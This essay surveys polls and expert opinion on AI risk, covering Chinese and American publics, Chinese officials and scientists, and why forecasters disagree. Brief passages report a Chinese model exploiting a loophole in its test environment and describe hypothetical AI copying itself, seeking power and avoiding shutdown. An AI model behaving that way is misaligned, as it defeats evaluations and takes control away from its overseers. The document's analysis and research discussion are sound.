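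Corvino and Li recruited the students through Treehole, an online message board that each university runs for current students only. They paid each respondent a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). Respondents collected the money through WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, so nobody could answer twice from one account. About 60% said they were men and 40% women. Neither university publishes its ratio of men to women, but indirect sources suggested a similar split, so Corvino and Li did not reweight the answers.

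Most of the questions came from American polls. The table groups the answers into agreement, disagreement, and neutral or unsure.

| Statement or question | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |
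| Support for a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| Worried about AI's effects on their own life | 31.2% | 49.1% | 20.1% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| Worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |

Corvino and Li interpret the answers on cooperation as a belief that AI will not be safe unless China and the United States work together. Probably most of the 60.7% who disagreed with the statement believed this, but a student who expected AI to be developed unsafely whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed. The share who thought cooperation could make AI safe is therefore at most 60.7%.

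The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of people, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. It received the fewest first places and the lowest total score. The ranking doesn't show how likely the students thought each cause was, and the misaligned AI option covered only one way AI could cause extinction. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would have ranked pandemics higher.

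AI also came last when Rethink Priorities asked adults in the United States a nearly identical question in 2023, so the result from China is not evidence that students there are unusually relaxed about AI.

When students were asked only about the risks of AI, 26.6% ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as their top concern, and existential risk received the second-largest number of first places. It came third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li combined all the rankings. Inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems all came lower. If those seven options were the full list, between 12% and 27% of students put existential risk first. In the UCL survey only 3.4% of researchers named it, but they had no list of options to choose from, as the students did.

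These two rankings are consistent, because a student may think both that nuclear war is much more likely than AI to end humanity and that extinction is among the worst things AI could cause. Newspapers can still draw opposite headlines from the same 1,028 people's answers, depending on which question they report.

### The comparison with Americans

Corvino and Li conclude that China's top students worry less about an existential threat from AI than their counterparts in the United States and Europe. But the Western figures they cite come from polls of all adults, not elite university students. The Beijing sample is younger, better educated and more male than the American or European public, and its male students were more optimistic than its female students (82.9% to 75.8%). Any of these differences could produce a gap between the samples that is unrelated to country.

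Most of the American polls also date from late 2022 or 2023, about a year before the students answered. Corvino and Li point out that AI advanced significantly in between.

The apparent gap between American adults and Beijing students depends heavily on the question. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of American adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 17.3% of the Beijing students were worried that it might threaten humanity. YouGov asked about likelihood, whereas the Beijing survey asked about worry. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates than YouGov when it added time limits such as 10 or 50 years. Corvino and Li copied the wording of Rethink Priorities' question about people's own lives, and on that question the students seem to have been somewhat more worried than Americans. Among Americans, 72% worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of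 the students, though part of that difference comes from the fifth of students who gave a neutral answer.

AI researchers may be a better comparison for these students, since both groups are highly educated and mostly male, and the students know more about AI than most people. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks or balance them, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. Among the students, 80% expected more good than harm and 7.5% disagreed. The questions were worded differently, but the students seem about as optimistic as researchers around the world. Support for slowing down was also similar, with 35% of the students supporting a pause and 35% of the AI Impacts respondents in October 2023 preferring slower progress.

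Chinese students combine optimism about AI with strong support for regulation. Corvino and Li consider this distinctive because optimists elsewhere tend to want fewer rules, but many AI researchers outside China also combine the two. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Pew found that AI experts in the United States are more optimistic than the public and also want more regulation.

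### Whether the students said what they thought

Survey respondents in an authoritarian state may give the answer that seems safe, which is mostly not a problem in surveys of American adults. The Beijing students answered anonymously, but they had to give a WeChat ID to receive their money, and WeChat accounts in China are tied to real identities. Corvino and Li consider two of their questions political, one about government regulation and one about cooperation with the United States. The majority agreed with the Chinese government's position on both.

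The answers on regulation may still be mostly sincere. Corvino and Li cite a November 2022 poll in which 82% of American adults, who had no reason to please the government, supported regulating AI. The answers on cooperation are harder to check because the American polls they cite asked about narrower matters, such as a ban on AI in drone warfare and sales of advanced chips to China.

The students named surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying risk of AI, although the Chinese state has invested heavily in cameras and facial recognition. This suggests that they were not simply repeating official opinion. A student afraid of the authorities could have chosen misinformation instead. But the question did not mention the state, and some students may have been thinking of companies that collect their data.

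Translation may also have changed the meaning of some questions. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used a Chinese term that means "frontier AI". The English phrase refers to AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. "Frontier" describes the most advanced systems of the day, so a student could reasonably have pictured a 2024 chatbot.

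Students at Tsinghua were less likely than those at Peking University to expect that AI would ever surpass human intelligence. Tsinghua focuses more on science, and more of its students said they knew AI well. If this pattern held among professionals, Chinese specialists would be more sceptical about powerful AI than other educated people. The AI Impacts results for graduates from Asia suggest the reverse. The two universities differ in many ways besides knowledge of AI, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts.

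### What is known about Chinese experts

The Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua, surveyed young and middle-aged students and scholars in fields related to AI. Corvino and Li cite the results, which were published in May 2023. In the survey, 76% thought "strong AI" could be achieved. The term covered everything from human-level machines to superintelligence. Most thought this would not happen before 2050.

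These scholars seem to have expected powerful AI later than the graduates from Asia in the AI Impacts survey, who by a fair estimate gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040. The gap is a further reason not to treat "educated in Asia" as meaning "Chinese". It may also come from the definition, since people thinking of superintelligence would name a later date than people thinking of machines that match human workers. Corvino and Li also report that around 90% of the scholars expected strong AI only after 2120. That figure deserves little weight, because it fits so poorly with the milder statement about 2050 that it may be a slip.

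The center also asked a Chinese sample, not limited to specialists, about a pause. Of the respondents, 27.4% wanted to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and another 5.7% wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models. Together they make up about a third, close to the 35% among the Beijing students. Far more, 90.8%, wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. People can support such a rule because of fraud or bad medical advice, so this figure is weak evidence of their views on catastrophe.

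The belief that Chinese experts worry less is therefore based mostly on the answers of people who are not experts. The Beijing students were the main group who said they did not fear for humanity, and much of the other evidence comes from polls of the public, such as an Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. The closest available estimate of the probability Chinese experts give to catastrophe is the 10% median among graduates from Asia, which is higher than the Western figures but covers a whole continent. The UCL survey reached researchers who work in China but did not ask them for a probability. There is no good evidence that Chinese AI researchers are less worried than American ones, and only weak evidence that they are not.

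Corvino and Li suggest that low concern may partly explain why China's position on AI risk has been less clear than those of other leading countries. Students' opinions are weak evidence for this, since students do not make policy, and 85% of those surveyed wanted the government to regulate AI. Some of the Chinese government's actions also suggest concern. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, in November 2023, and in July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety.

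Some of the best-known Chinese experts, in policy as well as computer science, have publicly stated serious concern about AI. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, has 25 authors, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan, all professors at Tsinghua. Grace and colleagues cite the paper as an example of prominent researchers who see AI as a possible threat to human existence. It does not show how many of their Chinese colleagues share this concern.

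## Why answers differ between countries

Polls of the general public show a much wider gap between China and the United States than surveys of AI researchers do. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025 (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025; survey dates from the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). In China, 69% said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35% in the United States (The New York Times, *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, 2026).

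The two countries fit a wider pattern. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, against 39% in advanced ones. In a 2026 poll of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also more nervous and less excited than most.

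American polls from the autumn of 2026 found the same unease. AP-NORC's October report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, put the share at 64%. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

Polls that cover many countries rarely include questions like Quinnipiac's. They mostly ask about benefits, excitement and worry, and Gillespie and colleagues found widespread worries about cybersecurity, misinformation and lost jobs, among other things. Someone who expects AI to improve medicine for a billion people, and also sees a 5% chance of extinction, could reasonably answer either way on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. So whatever explains the 34-point gap between the two publics may not explain beliefs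 about catastrophe, and it may not apply to researchers at all.

### Growth and useful products

Many Chinese people have seen technology improve their lives within one or two generations. The New York Times quotes the writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying over her apartment. AI is also more visible in daily life in China. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, and most of the leading chatbots are free. Bai Guo, a professor at a Shanghai business school, told the newspaper that people find such products useful, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote.

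International data fit this explanation. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% of people in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* summarises a 30-country poll in which excitement about AI seemed tied to people's economic outlook. But these are correlations, and hopeful people may simply try more AI products. Expecting AI to bring growth is also part of a good economic outlook, so people's answers about AI and the economy are not independent.

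Useful products do not seem to be enough to make people optimistic about AI. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time at work, yet Americans were among the most pessimistic people surveyed. Enthusiasm in China does not seem to depend on prosperity either. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes ten professionals in their twenties who met near Hangzhou in May 2026 to teach one another to build software with AI. Their generation faces 18.9% unemployment, so they may see AI as a way to manage without economic growth rather than as a benefit of it. However, a gathering for people who want to learn AI is unlikely to include many sceptics.

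Chinese researchers grew up with the same economic growth, so it could affect their answers too. It would explain why researchers educated in Asia gave higher probabilities to good outcomes than those educated in North America, but not why their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also higher.

### Leaders who promote AI and leaders who warn about it

The Chinese government presents AI mainly as a source of growth. A plan from August 2025 sets targets for AI to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to The New York Times, censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. China also has no independent trade unions, which are among the most vocal critics of AI in the West.

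Americans hear about AI largely from the companies that build it. *Mandate of AI*, an essay on the Chinese industry, argues that the state defines the future in China, while the industry does so in Silicon Valley. Some of Silicon Valley's AI leaders say their own product may be dangerous. Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its stock market listing (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

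The contrast has weakened because Chinese officials now warn about loss of control too. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the change. In September 2024, a framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator said nobody could rule out future AI obtaining resources on its own, copying itself and seeking power. A year later, the regulator added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

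In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. A shorter version of its article on the challenges of governing AI globally, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), published on the journal's website, warns that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may be only the journal's own view, and the article does not call for slower development. A companion piece on remedies, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), recommends firm safety limits but also room for industry to experiment.

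Almost all of these warnings came after the KPMG survey, so official optimism may well have contributed to the 69%. A new poll might find a lower figure, although officials still talk about AI differently from the Americans who warn of extinction. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that Chen's main concern was people using deepfakes and influence operations to disrupt society, and that he did not mention extinction.

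Researchers are less likely than the public to take their opinion of AI from officials, but those in companies do hear from their own leaders. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers debate. The German-language article *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) describes Chinese developers who dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy. In the interview collection *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics gives another reason for calm. He says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and think they can reuse American work on the hard problems of safety.

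Xu's explanation is already less convincing than it sounds. Thorbecke reports that an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot exploited a loophole in its closed test environment, and that a paper co-written by the founder of DeepSeek, another leading developer, called the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". If distance from the frontier was keeping Chinese developers calm, that effect should weaken over time.

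Chinese and American researchers may also imagine different routes to powerful AI. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who says Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Qian suggests that each side bases its expectations on its own strengths, since China has a strong robotics industry but few advanced chips. People who expect slow progress through robots have less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, so this cause applies more to experts than to the public. However, the evidence comes from what scientists write, and some Chinese companies now openly discuss self-improving AI. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

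### Trust in the state

People who believe their government will stop dangerous products have less reason to worry than people who expect no one to step in. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful.

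Trust may also be a result of optimism, since people who like a technology tend to approve of those in charge of it. Trust also matters more for some dangers than for others. A strict regulator can keep a harmful toy off the market, but it may not be able to control an AI system that the system's developers cannot control. Trust in the state is therefore a plausible explanation for the answers on benefits and risks, but a weaker one for beliefs about extinction.

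Experts can judge the rules themselves. In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who leads the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, describes tests that consumer AI products in China must pass before release. These rules are stronger than any American requirement but roughly match what leading American companies do voluntarily. A Chinese researcher could reasonably estimate a lower risk because of them. But the companies' newest systems may be dangerous before they reach consumers, and researchers are more likely than parents to know that.

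### Media coverage and rivalry

Chinese readers can find Western arguments about extinction without much trouble. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), a British diplomat on sabbatical collected 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI, including *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. The sources took no position on the essays in 85% of cases, and many summaries were serious and sympathetic. State media have also covered such warnings. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

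Editors did soften criticism of China. Only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned the competition between the two countries, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. Because the originals remain freely available, Duff thinks individual editors probably made these choices themselves.

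Each of the two most popular essays probably had more than a million readers in China, or about one person in a thousand. These readers are far too few to affect a national poll, but they follow technology closely, and many AI researchers may be among them. A lack of coverage could therefore help explain why the Chinese public worries less, but it is unlikely to explain why an expert would. Duff did not count American articles, so we cannot tell from his data how much more the American public reads about extinction.

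Rivalry between the United States and China gives people in both countries reasons to discount warnings. Chinese officials have described some American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei supports American limits on chip sales to China. In the United States, companies have used the race with China to argue for government spending. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the heads of the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI warned about China.

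Rivalry probably affects what people want done about AI more than how dangerous they think it is. Thompson summarises a common American argument that the country should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. That argument is compatible with believing AI is dangerous. Rivalry also hasn't stopped Chinese commentators from listening. One of the most popular Chinese accounts on AI called Amodei "gentle and elegant" while summarising the essay that attacks the Chinese government.

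### Safety organisations

The United States and Britain have many organisations whose staff study catastrophic AI risk full-time, brief journalists and train students. China seems to have far fewer, but good counts are lacking. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post giving one reader's impression, describes Chinese online forums on AI safety as populated mostly by expatriates and people outside the country, and much of their content as translated Western ideas. Corvino and Li, who surveyed the Beijing students, noted in 2024 that the state had not yet made major investments in safety research.

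AI safety organisations could raise public concern by getting their views into the news, but concern also leads donors and governments to fund these organisations. The effect on researchers looks small. People who work on existential risk give very high estimates of it, but they are too few to move the median in a survey of thousands unless they persuade others. A researcher in Shanghai who reads English can also follow the arguments without a local institute.

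### Words that do not translate exactly

Some of the gap between countries could come from the wording of the questions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a question about AI *anquan* may bring to mind hackers or public order more than AI that nobody can control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western understandings of safe AI differ fundamentally.

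"Existential risk" causes a different problem, because in English the phrase covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The *Qiushi* warning uses the ordinary Chinese word for survival, *shengcun*. A Chinese question about threats to human survival would leave out disempowerment, so respondents should give lower estimates. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also be read as the milder "intelligence burst".

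Pollsters can measure the effects of translation by randomly giving bilingual people the questionnaire in one language or the other. If the two groups answer differently, the wording or the language must be the cause. Translation is unlikely to account for a 34-point gap on a question as simple as whether benefits outweigh risks. It also cannot explain the UCL survey's results, since respondents in China answered in English. Translation matters most for Chinese-language surveys about extinction.

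### Habits on a rating scale

People in different countries may use the same scale differently. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson, 1995) found that students in Taiwan and Japan chose the midpoint more often than students in the United States and Canada, and that Americans chose the extremes most often. The differences were too small to change the comparisons between countries. If people in mainland China also prefer the midpoint, their answers should look more neutral than their opinions are, so this preference would not explain a figure as high as 69%.

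Anchoring vignettes can correct for differences in how people use rating scales. Respondents rate both themselves and a fictional person, who is described in the same way to everyone. For example, a questionnaire might describe Chen, who thinks AI will cause serious accidents but that people will always be able to switch it off. Respondents in two countries rate their own worry at 3 out of 5, but those in the first country rate Chen's worry at 2 and those in the second rate it at 4. The first group is therefore more worried than Chen and the second is less worried, although their own ratings are identical.

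Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues (2004) used this method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* to compare how much say people in China and Mexico thought they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the correction. The method works only if respondents apply the same standard to Chen as to themselves and understand the description the same way in both languages, so a poor translation can spoil it.

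### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Respondents may also hide an opinion that could get them into trouble. A list experiment estimates how many people hold such an opinion without identifying them. Researchers randomly split the sample, show one half four harmless statements, and show the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "the government is developing AI too fast". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% agree when asked directly, about half of those who hold the opinion are hiding it.

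This protection makes the estimates less precise. If answers vary by about one statement from person to person, two groups of 500 give a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. A survey as large as the one in Beijing could therefore detect widespread concealment but not a modest amount.

In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used the method in China and found that support for the political system was about 25 percentage points higher when they asked directly than when they used lists. If optimism about AI were inflated by the same amount, the Chinese figure in the KPMG survey would fall from 69% to 44%, still above the American 35%. The distortion for AI is probably smaller, because criticising AI is safer than criticising the government.

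Nobody appears to have used either method to study beliefs about an AI catastrophe. It is also unclear which answer a cautious person in China would choose. Pessimism about jobs contradicts the official message, but worry about losing control of AI has been consistent with it since September 2024.

### What Chinese scientists say and do

Candour is a bigger problem in public statements by Chinese scientists, because the scientists sign their names. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* advises caution in reading these statements, because experienced people generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and a prominent person may repeat a message on instruction. Statements are more informative when the leadership has not yet settled on a position.

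By that test, the early warnings deserve the most weight. Prominent Chinese experts endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the *Science* paper on extreme risks appeared in May 2024. Both came before the regulator's first text on loss of control, so the scientists were not repeating an official position. The official position has since moved closer to their views. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and suggests that members of this group may have influenced Xi's thinking.

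That circle now has an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues think these experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe.

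The government's support for the association is weaker evidence of concern. The association mainly represents China abroad, and it does not test AI models as its British and American counterparts do, although some of its member institutes run their own tests. Singer and colleagues think the Party backs it mostly because it wants a voice in international discussions. One member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI safety and may be there to speak for economic development.

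Two American publications gave different impressions of how worried China is about AI because they covered different groups. In March 2026 The New York Times asked where China's doomers were, drawing on evidence about the public and policymakers. In June WIRED ran *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, whose reporter had attended a conference in Beijing where experts discussed self-improving AI. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, similarly writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that many Chinese and American experts share concerns about where AI is heading. She knows these experts partly from unofficial talks between the two countries on risks such as loss of control, which researchers who consider those risks imaginary have little reason to attend.

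## Why experts who see the same evidence disagree

The widest gap in the surveys is between superforecasters and people who work on existential risk. The median at the Summit on Existential Security was 25%, about 66 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%.

Part of that factor of 66 comes from the questions, since the summit's question covered more outcomes and was asked more than three years later. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a study on AI risk thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. If that ratio were typical, the wording would explain a factor of five and leave a factor of about 13 to explain. Sceptics may not know the arguments, may expect slower progress, or may start from different assumptions about how the world works.

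### Familiarity with the arguments

If sceptics had never encountered the case for concern, explaining it to them should narrow the gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for signs of this. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. He doesn't date the responses, but they must be from June 2024 or later, because one of the texts he asked people to read came out that month.

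Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety.

| AI safety idea | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
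| Instrumental convergence | Agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. For comparison, 43% had never heard of, or had only heard of, empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine-learning theory. Since 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, at least 14% held that view without knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

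Field then asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, which he drew from 42 interviews with AI experts. The answers fell into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

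Many people don't fit neatly into either camp. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

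Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But worried people also read more about what worries them, so familiarity and concern could go together closely even if reading changed nobody's mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, and half of them go on to read the safety literature, while only 5% of the other 900 do. Then 53% of the readers (50 of 95) would be worried, compared with under 6% of the non-readers (50 of 905).

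Experts' existing beliefs can also influence which careers they choose, and so which concepts they learn. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his survey through a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which attracts people who already take the danger seriously and then teaches them the vocabulary. There were probably about seven of them, since every average he reports for this group is a multiple of one-seventh. Their average agreement that we can always turn AI off was 1.29 on a five-point scale, so if there were seven, none can have agreed. If all seven were among the roughly 25 people familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the share of that group who agreed from 15% to about 22%.

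Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts: a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text. An experiment of that size would miss a half-point shift on the scale more often than not.

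In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 1.8 times as high among respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines as in the whole sample. Even if thinking about the subject caused all of that difference, it would explain little of a 66-fold gap.

### Expectations about progress

People who expect faster progress should see more risk, and LEAP's ninth wave makes it possible to estimate how much more. In May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose these were the only two scenarios. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a probability of q should then say

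overall risk = (1 − q) × 2% + q × 10%

Two people might both put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If one thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, that person's overall estimate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If the other thinks it is 60% likely, the estimate is 6.8%. They disagree strongly about the technology, but their estimates of catastrophe differ only by a factor of 1.9. If one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, the factor would be five. The first difference would leave a factor of 35 unexplained in a 66-fold gap, and the second would leave a factor of 13.

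The calculation has limits. LEAP's scenarios stop at 2030, so two people could agree on them and still expect very different AI systems in 2060. LEAP also counts deaths of more than 10% of humanity, unlike the XPT extinction question and the summit question. The two conditional figures are medians from one panel, and a sceptic might give a figure far below 10% even in the rapid scenario.

The panellists' written reasons support the same conclusion as the arithmetic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before that point.

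### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a report on the project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in 2024 and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

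The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The institute expected the concerned people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

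The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be decisive. All participants argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

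| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Only one cited something like an argument from the other side, about how other species fared after humans appeared. So the debate itself changed people's estimates even less than the table suggests.

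Ignorance of the arguments can't easily explain this disagreement. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about its own position. This is stronger evidence against the familiarity explanation than Field's reading experiment, because the participants had weeks instead of minutes. But the institute chose sceptics who had already spent months debating AI in the XPT without being persuaded. Researchers who have never thought about the subject might change their views more.

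Other adversarial collaborations also rarely end with one side giving in. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that, of 29 scholars from 13 completed projects in various fields, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample left out scholars who gave up on a project, so the true record is probably worse. Many of these projects could run new experiments to test the disputed claim, which nobody can do for extinction by 2100.

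### Questions that would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, might shift someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers picked 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes and four for longer ones. The event in a good crux is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's estimate if it happened. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't, so the question is a good crux for her.

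For both groups, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would move to an estimate of 1% if superforecasters as a group came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but this would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that these shifts are simple deference, since people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something new if they change their minds.

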